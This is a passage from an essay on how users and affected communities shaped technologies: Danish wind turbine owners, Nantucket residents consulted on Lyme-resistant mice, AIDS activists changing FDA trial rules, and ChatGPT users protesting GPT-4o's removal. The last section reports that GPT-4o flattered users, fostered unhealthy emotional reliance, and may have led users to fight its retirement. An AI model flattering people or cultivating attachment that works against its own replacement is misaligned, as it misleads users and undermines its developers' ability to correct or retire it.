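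The critics have the better evidence on that question, though most of it is Danish. Norway's law went further than the Danish agreement because it gave workers a part in design as well as a right to be heard. Elgsaas and Hegna say that computers came into Norwegian workplaces largely without conflict, and they credit this mostly to the unions' involvement and section 12. But the absence of conflict could equally reflect the habit of consensus that Kraft and Bansler describe, and workers can accept a system peacefully without having influenced it. Comparing similar Norwegian firms where workers did and did not use their right to take part would be much more informative.

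The dispute was also about methods. Bansler and Kraft accepted that the approach had changed, but argued that it had gone from a strategy for giving workers power to a set of techniques for designers. They expected managers in the United States, where few private sector workers had a union, to pick the techniques that suited them and call the result empowerment. Kyng agreed that the idea of resources under workers' control had almost vanished from participatory design. He still thought the techniques gave users more leverage than conventional design did, at least where wider conditions supported their influence. That is a large concession, because the experience at *Aftonbladet* had shown how much depended on management even in Sweden.

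### Changes that came later

In their retrospective, Bødker and colleagues find it ironic that the projects coincided with little change in the workplace in the early 1980s, when Swedish unions were stronger than ever. The projects contributed to laws and agreements, but production did not change and work did not become more rewarding. By 2000 the unions were weaker, yet production had changed in the direction workers had proposed, with strong support from top managers. Large companies had come to see their employees' skills as a resource, and cheap, adaptable software had replaced many centrally run systems.

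This looks something like level 4, a changed trajectory, but it is hard to attribute to the unions. Perhaps their ideas helped make the change possible, but the timing fits better with employers adopting those ideas once they had their own business reasons.

TCO, a Swedish union confederation for professional employees, had a clearer effect on computer equipment. It set up a certification scheme for computers and display screens, and support from user organisations helped make its label a selling point. Bødker and colleagues estimated in 2000 that more than 100 million people worldwide were using equipment certified under its 1995 or 1999 standards, most of them without knowing that a union was behind the label. This effect is also level 3, and it reached far beyond Sweden because the label covered equipment used in almost every kind of computer work. Manufacturers wanted the label to help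 them sell, so TCO did not need a seat in any of their design teams. Computers had already spread through offices by the time of those standards, so TCO's most far-reaching influence on design came fairly late.

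## Turbine owners and the design of Danish wind power

UTOPIA's newspaper software lost out to cheaper machines developed for other customers. At about the same time, Danish blacksmiths, farmers and hobbyists were building small wind turbines, and their type of machine overtook its rivals. The US government spent twenty times as much as Denmark on wind power research between 1975 and 1988, according to Sovacool (2012), yet by 1990 Danish manufacturers had supplied 45% of the world's turbine capacity. The early turbines' owners had organised, published the machines' faults and pressed for safer ones. If these owners helped cause the Danish success, early users changed the course of a whole technology, which is level 4.

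### Small machines and large ones

Garud and Karnøe's *Bricolage versus breakthrough* compares how Denmark and the United States developed wind turbines. Danish builders, owners and researchers relied on bricolage, making do with whatever was at hand, and each made small improvements to what others had done. The US programme aimed for a technical breakthrough. It spent about $486 million between 1974 and 1992, three-quarters of it on large turbines and the rest on small ones, but neither part produced a viable machine.

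According to an EBSCO reference article, state programmes in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark also favoured turbines of several megawatts, most of which were too unreliable or expensive to compete. Germany's GROWIAN, a well-known failure, had a capacity of 3 megawatts, more than fifty times that of the 55-kilowatt turbines Danish companies were selling in the early 1980s.

In *Økær Vind Energi 1977*, the Danish blade maker Grove-Nielsen calls those 55-kilowatt machines the "working horses" of California's wind boom of 1982 to 1986. Mortensen (2018), in *The Valuation History of Danish Wind Power*, quotes a Californian buyer of 138 Danish turbines who called them "more reliable and technically ahead of the American ones". A customer announcing a large order has a reason to praise it, but the Danish market share suggests many other buyers agreed.

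### Owners who published the faults

In the mid-1970s a Danish builder called Christian Riisager connected a home-made turbine to the electricity grid and watched his meter run backwards. He began selling 22-kilowatt machines in 1976. Winds of Change, an online history of the Danish pioneers, recounts that one of his first customers was a journalist, Torgny Møller. In May 1978 Møller brought the other owners together to found an association. His invitation excluded the electricity utilities because their interests conflicted with the owners'.

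The owners had good reason to organise, since they were in effect testing the turbines. In an anniversary history by Denmark's main wind research department (DTU Wind Energy, 2019), former association director Asbjørn Bjerre recalls that manufacturers sold turbines without testing them first. Many turbines soon broke down, and most of the manufacturers went out of business. Some of the manufacturers that followed tried to hide their problems.

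Turbine owners sent their output figures to the association by postcard, and Møller's magazine printed monthly results for nearly every turbine in Denmark, with the reasons for any stoppages. Buyers used the figures to check whether the manufacturers' brochures were true, according to Winds of Change, and every member of parliament received a copy of the magazine.

The owners therefore had some influence over manufacturers without attending design meetings, because a company whose turbines kept failing could expect to lose sales. It helped that a wind turbine does only one job, so anyone can compare two of them by the electricity they produce and the days they stand idle. Users of a general-purpose technology would find it much harder to agree on what to measure.

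### The backup brake

If a turbine's brake fails in a strong wind and the generator no longer holds the rotor back, the rotor can speed up until it breaks apart. Self-builders described such runaways at their early meetings. Winds of Change's *OVE (The Organisation for Sustainable Energy)* explains that eight people from this network formed a safety group in February 1978 because no public authority was able to deal with the problem.

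Grove-Nielsen belonged to the group, but his blades had no backup brake. On 2 September 1978, a turbine at Herborg spun out of control and threw off all three blades. Thirteen days later, another turbine's mechanical brakes failed during a storm at Stoholm, and the top of the turbine came down while its owner stood inside the tower. Grove-Nielsen then stopped producing the blades.

At first he planned to slow the rotor with parachutes. One of his customers, a self-builder called Henry Jørgensen, warned him that owners would get annoyed if the parachutes came out too often and would cut the wires. Jørgensen suggested that he look instead at the Gedser turbine, which the engineer Johannes Juul had designed for a utility in the 1950s. The tips of its blades could turn to act as air brakes.

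Juul's system was hydraulic, but Grove-Nielsen used springs so that the tips would work on their own, even if the self-builder had made mistakes elsewhere. He delivered the first set on 13 November 1978 to Karl Erik Jørgensen, the blacksmith whose turbine had failed at Herborg. A few days later they disabled the mechanical brake in a fresh wind and let the rotor speed up until the tips came out and slowed it down.

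Henry Jørgensen's advice is a good example of what users can add to a design. He knew how owners would treat a safety device that got in their way, which an engineer could easily have overlooked. He steered Grove-Nielsen away from a bad option while the change was still easy to make, and an experienced utility engineer provided the solution.

The brake then spread with the blades that Grove-Nielsen began supplying in 1980 to Vestas, Nordtank and Bonus, three of the companies that came to dominate the industry. He says he practically had a monopoly at the time. The safety group had published its rules in June 1979. By 1988, according to IEA Wind (1988), most parties at an international expert meeting agreed that every turbine needed at least two independent safety systems of different types, each able to limit the speed by itself. A tip brake combined with a mechanical brake meets that requirement.

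The link between the Danish runaways and the international rule is less certain. Engineers often install a second safety system, and the Gedser turbine had tip brakes two decades earlier. But the runaways could plausibly have influenced the rule through the head of the Danish test station, who chaired the first international committee on turbine standards in 1987.

Grove-Nielsen's blades also spread a feature that had nothing to do with safety. Older Danish turbines turned anticlockwise, as did the first small model from the Tvind schools. The Tvind collective did not appeal to Grove-Nielsen's wife, Tove, who suggested that his blades should turn the other way, and clockwise rotation became the world standard. So a feature's wide adoption is weak evidence that users wanted it, or even that it was better.

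### Approval in return for a subsidy

The government set up a test station for small turbines at the Risø research centre in 1978. From August 1979 the state paid 30% of the cost of a new turbine if Risø had approved the design. A manufacturer without approval would have had to compete with machines that cost the buyer almost a third less. The state later reduced the grant in steps and ended it in 1986.

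At first, Risø's engineers had no complete set of design rules and relied on ordinary engineering judgement. Owners reported faults to the manufacturers and then to Risø, and after breakdowns owners and manufacturers demanded better methods. In the early 1980s the engineers produced a simple set of loads that a turbine had to withstand. Peter Hjuler Jensen, who ran the approval scheme, admits that they did some of this work on "something resembling the back of a napkin". To be safe, they made the first turbines perhaps five to ten times stronger than necessary, which probably helps explain why the machines lasted in California.

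Risø could use its approval of turbines to stop other manufacturers from repeating a mistake that one company had made. In December 1980, a blade broke in a storm on a 55-kilowatt Vestas turbine at Hinnerup. The turbine limited its power by turning partly out of the wind, which put extra strain on the blades. Risø then banned this method of control for all manufacturers. Grove-Nielsen, who had made the blade, thinks the main causes were its weak construction and a production flaw. Vestas had to replace the blades on every 55-kilowatt turbine it had delivered.

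The owners also won a dispute over secrecy. When Risø solved a technical problem with one make of turbine, the manufacturers' association did not want competitors to see the solution. The owners wanted it published, partly because several makes had the same faults. Politicians became involved, and it was settled that Risø's work and results would be public. This account comes from Bjerre, who was on the winning side, but it is the best example of owners getting something that manufacturers opposed.

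The brake and the approval rules are level 3 changes. Owners clearly contributed to both, along with self-builders and government engineers.

### Rival explanations

Subsidies mattered, because without them far fewer people would have bought a turbine and had faults to report. But the US government spent much more and got less for it. Californian demand was also vital to the Danish companies, and Danish owners had done nothing to create it. But US manufacturers were closer to the same wind farms and could sell to them too, so demand does not explain why buyers preferred Danish turbines. The Californian customer who praised the Danish turbines credited the Danish government's early funding of development.

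The Netherlands is a closer comparison to Denmark than the United States is. It had similar winds and began supporting wind power at about the same time. It had ten to fifteen turbine manufacturers in the early 1980s, but only one by 2000. Dutch research was good, but manufacturers made little use of it. Denmark had closer contact between owners, manufacturers and researchers, and it also subsidised buyers earlier. Either difference could account for the result.

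Another possibility is that small turbines were simply the right place to start. The results of the four programmes allow a rough test:

| | Small turbines | Large turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Developed into today's commercial machines | Performed poorly |
| United States | No viable machine from a quarter of the research money | No viable machine from three-quarters of the money |

Gipe and Möllerström (2022), in *An overview of the history of wind turbine development*, trace modern turbines to the small Danish machines made for farms. Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power*, confirms that Denmark's large turbines did badly by comparison. Starting small was probably important, but it wasn't enough, because the United States funded small turbines too. If small turbines received a quarter of US wind funding throughout, they got about five times what Denmark spent on all its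 wind research.

The owners' influence is also difficult to separate from the effect of turbine size. A farmer could afford a 22-kilowatt turbine, and hundreds of farmers with similar machines soon discovered what went wrong with them, while a government with one giant prototype had far fewer failures to learn from.

Denmark's farm-machinery industry supplied factories and experience, but the winning design came from elsewhere. Vestas, which made farm equipment and cranes, had first tried a Darrieus turbine, which spins around a vertical axis. It dropped that design after seeing the results of the Herborg turbine, which Karl Erik Jørgensen had developed with a young inventor, Henrik Stiesdal. In 1979, a year after the runaway, Vestas bought a licence to build the Herborg turbine.

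Luck also played a part. Grove-Nielsen had no income while he was working on the brake, and his bank refused him a loan. A contact in the renewable energy movement approached a professor on the board of an innovation foundation, and a week later a cheque for 50,000 kroner arrived. Without it the company would probably have failed, though somebody else might have revived Juul's brake.

The main scholarly challenge comes from Hendry and Harborne's 2011 reply to Garud and Karnøe. *(Wind) Power to the People* (Hudson, 2017) summarises their argument, which accepts that the tinkerers were important early on but holds that science and large budgets then took over. The growth of the machines supports this view. Danish turbines went from about 15 kilowatts to 10 megawatts, well beyond the size that the failed state programmes had attempted, and engineers could not have built machines that large by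 relying on postcards and blacksmiths' workshops.

Wind power did change course, since manufacturers developed large turbines by gradually enlarging a small Danish design. The owners were one cause among several, and nobody has measured how much they contributed. Much of the evidence comes from participants, and the academic accounts are not independent of each other, since Karnøe supervised Mortensen's thesis. Mortensen also worked for Siemens' wind business. This is still stronger evidence for a level 4 effect than the Scandinavian computing projects provide, because the owners' demands came before the industry's success and there are specific links between the two.

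### Owners and their neighbours

The owners had bought their turbines and earned money from them, so they were not an affected community in the strict sense. They wanted the technology to succeed. Their demands helped other people when their interests coincided. The backup brake, for example, protects passers-by as well as the owner's investment.

For a time many neighbours were also part-owners, so those who heard a turbine's noise also shared its income. Local people often bought a turbine together, and more than 250,000 Danes held shares at one point, according to Winds of Change's *Danske Vindkraftværker (DV)*. The tax rules encouraged this by exempting the income of small investors who lived in the turbine's municipality or a neighbouring one, as Wind-Works' *Community-Owned Wind Development in Germany, Denmark, and the Netherlands* explains.

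Noise and the effect on the landscape matter most to people without shares, and both were foreseeable. In 1975 a wind power committee of the Danish Academy of Technical Sciences mentioned them in a report that argued for building turbines. The committee expected engineers to solve the noise problem, accepted that turbines might spoil the view, and left both out of its calculations. Its members had little reason to give either effect much weight.

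Opposition grew as projects became larger and lost their local owners, and several municipalities have stopped approving them. Researchers at DTU Wind Energy who interviewed residents found that people often objected to the planning process and felt that nobody had listened. The government committee that now advises on the technical rules for turbines includes owners, manufacturers and insurers, but the Danish Energy Agency's *Advisory Committee* lists no representative of the turbines' neighbours.

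## Island residents and the design of tick-resistant mice

Many of the Danes who lived near large wind turbines felt that nobody had listened to them. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), consulted the people who would live near his project before his team began any experiments. In the summer of 2016, he went to Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off the Massachusetts coast, and asked residents whether he should create genetically engineered mice and release them there to reduce Lyme disease. He promised to drop the project, Mice Against Ticks, if they refused. Ten years later, nobody has released any of the mice or held a vote, but the residents have influenced the research.

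### How the mice would block Lyme disease

Ticks hatch without the Lyme bacterium. In the eastern United States, they mostly pick it up by biting infected white-footed mice, and they can then pass it to people they bite. If most of the mice were immune, far fewer ticks would carry the bacterium. Vaccinated mice make protective antibodies, but their offspring do not inherit this ability. The team wants to use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to add the DNA for these antibodies to the mouse genome, so that each generation is immune from birth.

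To spread the new gene, the team would release many engineered mice in early spring, when few wild mice are alive. In WBUR's *One Step Closer To Making Mice That Fight Lyme, Scientists Ask Nantucket* (2017), Esvelt suggested releasing up to 100,000 on Nantucket, which has about 50,000 mice at the end of winter. Two-thirds of the island's mice would then carry two copies of the gene. If all the mice survived and bred equally well, about 89% of the next generation would inherit at least one copy, because the chance of inheriting none would be one in nine (⅓ × ⅓). Laboratory-bred mice will probably survive and breed less well than wild mice, however.

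The plan suits an island because few mice arrive from elsewhere to dilute the gene. In principle, the team could also reverse the change by trapping the engineered mice and restocking with ordinary ones.

### What residents chose and what scientists had already settled

According to *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019), the consultation began in December 2015, when ecologists, ethicists, regulators and some island representatives met at MIT and agreed that the idea was feasible enough to take to the islands. The scientists then presented it to about 30 people at a meeting of Nantucket's Board of Health, to the health agents of the six towns on Martha's Vineyard, and to about 100 residents and visitors at a library in Edgartown.

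One option was a gene drive, which passes a gene to more offspring than normal inheritance would, so a small release can change a large population.

| Design choice | Options | Who settled it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Against the Lyme bacterium, against ticks, or both | Residents strongly preferred both, in an informal show of hands |
| Source of the DNA | Only white-footed mice, or other species as well | A smaller majority of residents seemed to prefer only white-footed mice, judging by conversations after the meetings |
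| Method of spread | A mass release, or a local gene drive that would need far fewer mice | The preference for native DNA ruled out a local drive using CRISPR genes |
| Self-propagating gene drive | None | The scientists refused to build one under any circumstances |

The vote for both kinds of immunity was easy, since protection against ticks would also block the other diseases they carry. The preference for native DNA is better evidence of the residents' influence because it made the work harder. The team could have saved time by using known antibodies from house mice or humans. Instead it had to find the antibody genes in vaccinated white-footed mice, which last shared an ancestor with house mice about 25 million years ago. Joanna Buchthal, who led much of the laboratory work, told WBUR that this took a very long time and many wrong turns.

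The scientists had not steered people towards native DNA, either. They thought people preferred it because of a mistaken belief that DNA never moves between distant species, and they told audiences that a quarter of the cow genome came from snakes. Their measurement of the preference was weak, though, because they never asked for a show of hands on it. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* still presents it as the majority's choice, and in a profile reposted by Giving Compass, Esvelt says that residents "wanted the mice to be 100 percent mice."

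Residents had less influence over the gene drive than this suggests. According to Buchthal and colleagues, the islands appealed to Esvelt partly because a mass release of mice might work there without a drive, and the plan was to study the ecological effects of immune mice before adding one. The residents ruled out an option that the scientists were in no hurry to use. The scientists had themselves ruled out a self-propagating drive because it would probably spread to the mainland and to every other population of white-footed mice. Islanders could not have consented to that spread on behalf of people elsewhere.

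The scientists had also chosen the general approach before they arrived. At Edgartown, people asked about free Lyme tests and about killing raccoons or skunks, but the scientists offered only versions of an engineered mouse. In their defence, the islands had already had years to choose another approach. Sam Telford, a tick researcher on the team, had worked with Nantucket for 30 years and Martha's Vineyard for 20 without persuading either to commit to any measure, including reducing the number of deer, which adult ticks feed on.

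The search for native antibodies is a changed research decision, so the case is at level 2. It will reach level 3, a changed design, if the team builds a white-footed mouse that matches the residents' preferences.

### Ninety raised hands

A reporter for the podcast Undiscovered attended the Edgartown meeting for the episode *Mouse's Vineyard*. After more than an hour of talk and questions, Esvelt asked who wanted him to keep working on the mice, and about 90 people raised their hands. Leslie Serchuck, an infectious disease doctor and bioethicist in the audience, immediately objected. She argued that if nobody was opposed, people had probably not understood how much was uncertain. Esvelt agreed that scientists understand ecosystems about as well as two-year-olds do, but said that doing nothing was also a choice.

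Afterwards he told the reporter that explaining the technical details doesn't affect whether people support a proposal. In his view, they care about who is developing it, why, and whether the developers will profit. If he is right, the raised hands mostly measured trust in the team. That would fit events in Key West, Florida, in 2012, when residents attacked a plan to release mosquitoes engineered by the company Oxitec. Their main complaint was that nobody had asked their permission, though they also had questions about ecology.

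The people at the meeting were also a poor sample of the island's residents. The podcast gives the population as 115,000, so fewer than one person in a thousand attended, and opponents of genetic engineering may have stayed at home.

According to *Driving towards ecotechnologies*, each island's health boards later appointed a steering committee that included a vocal sceptic. This was a sensible answer to Serchuck's worry, because a sceptic with a permanent seat can raise problems as they appear, rather than only during a one-afternoon workshop. The same paper says the committees govern the project, but Graziadei, in *Plan For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket*, a local news report from about 2022, describes an ad hoc committee that was weighing the proposal. It is therefore unclear whether the committees could stop the project or only advise on it.

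### The power to refuse

The residents' veto depends on a promise by Esvelt's team, which he told WBUR in 2017 was "committed to walking away if the community ever says no". He admitted that this had become a little nerve-racking now that they had done some of the work. Malcolm MacNab, then chairman of Nantucket's Board of Health, wanted the island's voters to decide at Town Meeting, the assembly where residents vote on local business. "I don't think it would be fair for us to make that decision," he said in MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme*. By about 2022 he was predicting a community vote "of some kind".

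Federal regulators, by contrast, have formal power, since the team needs their approval even for a field trial. It is much less clear that a town could legally block a release that regulators had approved. Dawson (2026), in *Chilmark attempts regulation of tick sprays; state says no*, reports that the Martha's Vineyard town's health officials drafted rules for all-natural tick sprays, but the state would not let the town adopt them. Engineered mice would fall under different rules, but the episode shows that a town does not always control what people do about its ticks. EPSRC could withhold the money for the balloon at its stage gate, but the islanders have nothing comparable to withhold and depend on the scientists to keep their word.

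The promise is probably fairly reliable in practice. Esvelt wants other researchers to copy this approach, and has said that the world could use an example of scientists accepting a refusal. Breaking a public promise would discredit the approach as well as the mice. MacNab also thought the project could not succeed unless residents accepted it.

Deciding what would count as a refusal is harder. Nantucket is a single town, but Martha's Vineyard has six, and mice could cross from a town that voted yes into one that voted no. The islands' populations grow roughly tenfold in summer, and seasonal residents, who can also catch Lyme disease, have no vote in local government. Buchthal and colleagues leave governance outside the scope of their paper, but they argue that individual informed consent is the wrong model because nobody on an island could opt out of living with the mice. A majority would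 have to decide for everyone, as it does when a town builds a road.

### The project in 2026

At Edgartown, Esvelt said the mice might be ready in seven years. It took until 2024 to show that laboratory mice could inherit resistance. Buchthal, Chory and colleagues published the results in April 2026 as *Heritable immunization of mice against Lyme disease enables ecological disease prevention*. Their first engineered mice made the antibody in the liver, in erratic amounts, and had no significant protection. A redesigned version produced at least 1,000 times as much antibody, and six generations of mice inherited it.

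The researchers put ten ticks on each mouse, from a batch in which 70% carried the bacterium. Three weeks later they let uninfected young ticks feed on the same mice. Eighty percent of the engineered mice infected none of these young ticks. A single copy of the gene gave strong protection, which matters because many mice born after a release would have only one.

These were house mice, though. The team can now edit the genome of white-footed mice but has not yet given them the antibody. The 2026 design also falls short of both of the residents' preferences. It protects against Lyme disease but not against ticks, and it uses DNA from other species. The antibody comes from a house mouse, and CAG, the genetic switch that makes the mice produce so much of it, combines viral, chicken and rabbit DNA. This doesn't break a promise, because these animals were never meant for release. *Proposal For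 Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket* (Graziadei, 2024) reports that Esvelt assured Nantucket's Select Board in October 2024 that the wild mice would carry antibodies from vaccinated white-footed mice.

The team still has to show that a mouse built only from native DNA would be as well protected. If it is less protected, residents will have to choose between native DNA and better protection. That trade-off, which nobody could quantify in 2016, is a small-scale example of the Collingridge dilemma.

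The next step is a field trial on one or more small, mostly uninhabited islands. The team plans to compare the effects of releasing resistant mice with those of releasing an equal number of ordinary mice, and to leave another island without any release for comparison. It has collected preliminary data on candidate islands for several years, but no trial has begun. Regulators have no clear precedent for deliberately releasing an engineered mammal, and the scientists told Nantucket officials that the government would probably need a new permitting process. Telford called the project "something for our children's children" in the Vineyard Gazette's *Scientists Make Leap in Creating Lyme Resistant Mice*.

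Opposition so far has come mainly from individuals. One reader of that article commented that she was not at all comfortable with genetic engineering and recommended a repellent instead. Allison Snow, an ecologist who attended the Nantucket meeting in about 2022, said she was not against the project but wanted many more ecologists to examine it. Residents have repeatedly asked what would happen to hawks and other animals that eat mice, and the scientists plan to study this in the trial. Organised opposition may not appear until a release is close. Only about two dozen people came to the meeting Snow attended, and the approval of 2016 is weak evidence of how a different set of voters will feel in the 2030s.

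### Why the islands could be asked

The sea made this kind of consent possible by keeping the mice, and so most of the effects, among the people who would vote on them. It also makes a mistake easier to undo. The islands had health boards and town meetings that could represent residents. Esvelt told Undiscovered that he picked the islands partly because their residents were unusually well educated and used to local democracy, so consent would be easier to get there than almost anywhere else. Success on Nantucket would therefore be weak evidence that the method works elsewhere.

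It also helped that the team had built nothing and, as far as anyone knew, had no rival. If residents had refused in 2016, the scientists would have given up only an idea. A refusal in 2017 would have meant abandoning a year's work, and a refusal now would mean abandoning a decade's. And when only one group is developing a technology, development ends if that group keeps its promise to stop.

Some of these conditions would not hold on the mainland. Mainland mice would dilute the gene, so a town there would need either repeated mass releases or a local drive. *Rodent-targeted approaches to reduce acarological risk of human exposure to pathogen-infected Ixodes* describes the difficulty as finding a middle ground between continual releases, which are expensive, and a self-propagating drive, which might spread out of control. Esvelt's laboratory is working on drives designed to stay within a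 town's borders, but that research is at an early stage and uses other rodents.

Unlike a project on an island, a technology used worldwide affects people who don't share an electorate, and its uses are too varied for a single yes-or-no decision to cover. If one developer accepts a refusal, a competitor can carry on. Developers could still consult people before building each new version, as Esvelt did, but no town meeting could give permission on behalf of everyone affected.

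## Changes won late by AIDS patients and by ChatGPT users

Nantucket's residents had influence partly because the scientists had not built anything yet. People with AIDS in the United States started from a much worse position in the late 1980s. The law on proving that a drug works was 25 years old, and regulators, researchers and companies had organised their work around it, but patients still changed how officials applied it. In August 2025, ChatGPT users got OpenAI to bring back a model that had been in use for more than a year. Both cases count against the idea that outsiders must get involved early to have any influence, although the ChatGPT users won far less.

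### Learning how trials work

Since 1962 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to judge whether a new drug works, as well as whether it is safe. The usual evidence is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the new drug and who gets a placebo or an older treatment. In 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. Patients could rarely get other experimental drugs outside a trial, and many expected to die before the trials ended.

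On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand people tried to shut down the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 200 of them. Many belonged to ACT UP, a protest movement that had begun in New York the year before. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) recounts that ACT UP's New York chapter had also written a 35-page handbook on drug approval. Two weeks after the protest, a small group took a short list of priorities to a meeting with FDA officials.

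Few of the leading activists had any scientific training. Mark Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't know, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Activists often started with the written plan of a trial that patients had been asked to join, then learned the biology and regulations behind it.

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies this learning as one of the main reasons researchers took the activists seriously. The virologist Douglas Richman said he would have punished a medical student for the mistakes in Harrington's first lecture to his research group, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor.

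### Who could join a trial, and who could get the drug without one

The activists knew why trials were going wrong. Researchers wanted clean data, so they turned away people who had taken other medicines or had unusual test results. One New York site screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three eligible. Patients who got in had good reasons to break the rules. Some mixed and shared their pills so that nobody would take only a placebo, and others dropped out.

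Martin Delaney, who ran a San Francisco group called Project Inform, argued at a 1988 meeting of infectious disease specialists that making a trial the only way to get a drug was ruining the trials. If patients could get the drug elsewhere, he said, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the trial's instructions.

Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral division, argued that if everyone could have an unproven drug, few would join the trials that show which drugs work, and later patients would suffer. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, had shared this worry, but in June 1989 he changed his mind and said of patients that it was unnecessary "to hold a gun to their heads". He backed parallel track, a proposal from New York activists to give a drug free to people who could not join its trial, once it had passed the first safety tests.

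Some government statisticians agreed with the activists that more patients should be eligible for trials. One of them, David Byar, argued that patients in a properly randomised trial could take other medicines without spoiling the comparison, since chance tends to spread those medicines evenly between the groups. Doctors would also learn more about the patients they actually treat from a trial with a mixed group. However, a trial with broad entry rules is less efficient. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles supporting broader entry and praising patients' involvement, one by Byar and other statisticians and one by a leading AIDS researcher.

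Many of these ideas were already standard in cancer research, so the activists' achievement was to get AIDS researchers to use them. The activists also changed some of their own views. Jim Eigo of ACT UP had seen no need for placebos, but by 1991 he accepted that a short placebo trial could sometimes be the fastest way to answer an important question.

Fauci's institute at first offered activists an advisory group alongside its network of AIDS trials. The activists wanted seats on the committees that chose which trials to fund. In May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and police arrested 82. After a year of such pressure, Fauci opened the network's meetings and gave 22 community representatives a committee seat each. Unlike the participants in the Dutch workshops, they were now present when decisions were made. They also had bargaining power,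 because a trial fails if patients refuse to join it or ignore its rules.

### Faster approval and the activists' doubts

A trial that counts deaths and serious illnesses can take years. Activists wanted the FDA to accept a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for those outcomes. They proposed the CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. The manufacturer would have to confirm the benefit after the drug went on sale.

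The statisticians were less helpful here. A low CD4 count predicts that a patient will become ill, but a drug that raises the count won't necessarily keep the patient well. Some heart drugs had improved the accepted marker while tripling the risk of sudden death. The FDA's advisers nevertheless endorsed CD4 counts in February 1991, and in 1992 the agency adopted the activists' proposal under the name "accelerated approval". The table shows what longer trials found about three early decisions. The first decision was based on a trial that researchers had stopped after about a year, not on CD4 counts.

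| Decision | What a longer trial found |
|---|---|
| March 1990: AZT for people with HIV but no symptoms | 1993: three-year survival was 92% with immediate treatment and 93% with deferred treatment |
| July 1991: advisers back ddI, by 5 votes to 2 | 1992: patients benefited, as their CD4 counts had suggested |
| April 1992: advisers back ddC combined with AZT, by 8 votes to 3 | 1993: 39% became seriously ill or died on the combination, against 42% on AZT alone and 43% on ddC alone, which was not a significant difference |

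The 1993 AZT result is less clear than it looks, because 282 of the 872 people in the deferred group chose to start AZT before they had symptoms. But in both disappointing trials, the treatment raised CD4 counts more than the alternative did without helping people live longer.

Some activists who had fought for faster approval now had doubts about it. Harrington and others had left ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group, which argued in 1994 that accelerated approval might reward companies for imitating AZT when patients needed new kinds of drugs. It also complained that some companies were avoiding the follow-up studies they owed. The group did not ask the FDA to abandon the policy, but for the next generation of drugs it wanted trials with as many as 5,000 people, and separate access for patients who could not wait. Activists in San Francisco, who answered calls from those patients,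 thought their New York colleagues had begun to think too much like scientists.

Both sides had a point. The drug ddI did turn out to work, and patients with no other option could not have waited for proof. But the FDA's promise to withdraw a drug that failed its follow-up studies was hard to believe when only three HIV drugs were on the market.

The activists reached level 3 because they changed rules that govern how researchers design trials and what evidence a drug needs. Their influence on approval is harder to isolate, because conservative think tanks and a White House council on competitiveness were also pressing for faster approval, and drug companies stood to profit from it. The evidence is better for parallel track and the entry rules. Activists wrote the first proposal for parallel track, and several experts credited them with the change to the entry rules. Robert Levine, an ethicist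 at Yale, said the problem with blanket exclusions hadn't occurred to him until Harrington explained it. Much of this evidence comes from interviews by Epstein, who declares his sympathy for the movement but also reports its mistakes at length.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the menu. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The model came back only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

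OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The restored service differed slightly from the old one. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it might switch a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to another model, whichever one the user had picked.

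On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more ways to adjust their style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the demand. *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (Thurrott, 2026) reports that only paying subscribers could choose a model by then. If the total included free users, most of the people counted could not have chosen GPT-4o. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

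Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which connects other programs to its models. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. Wu reports that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so even users with the technical skill to switch to the API could not get exactly the same model back.

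Putting a model back on a menu does not change its design. OpenAI says that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which would be level 3. But it said this while explaining why users no longer needed GPT-4o, and it has published nothing showing what the designers would have done without the feedback. Any influence on GPT-5.1 was also brief, because that model left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

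### When attachment is the worry

GPT-4o had a known tendency to please people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update because it made the model too flattering. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements over GPT-4o. A member of OpenAI's technical staff later wrote online that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

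*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement. If so, users' protests against losing the model are poor evidence that it was good for them. Some users wrote as if they were grieving. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user compares the model to a friend and describes crying all morning.

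But many of the objections were more ordinary. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Other posts objected to disrupted work, the lack of notice, or the loss of the right to choose. Attachment is not always harmful. Wu cites interviews with 18 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who found the relationship rewarding, though people who keep using a chatbot are likely to think well of it.

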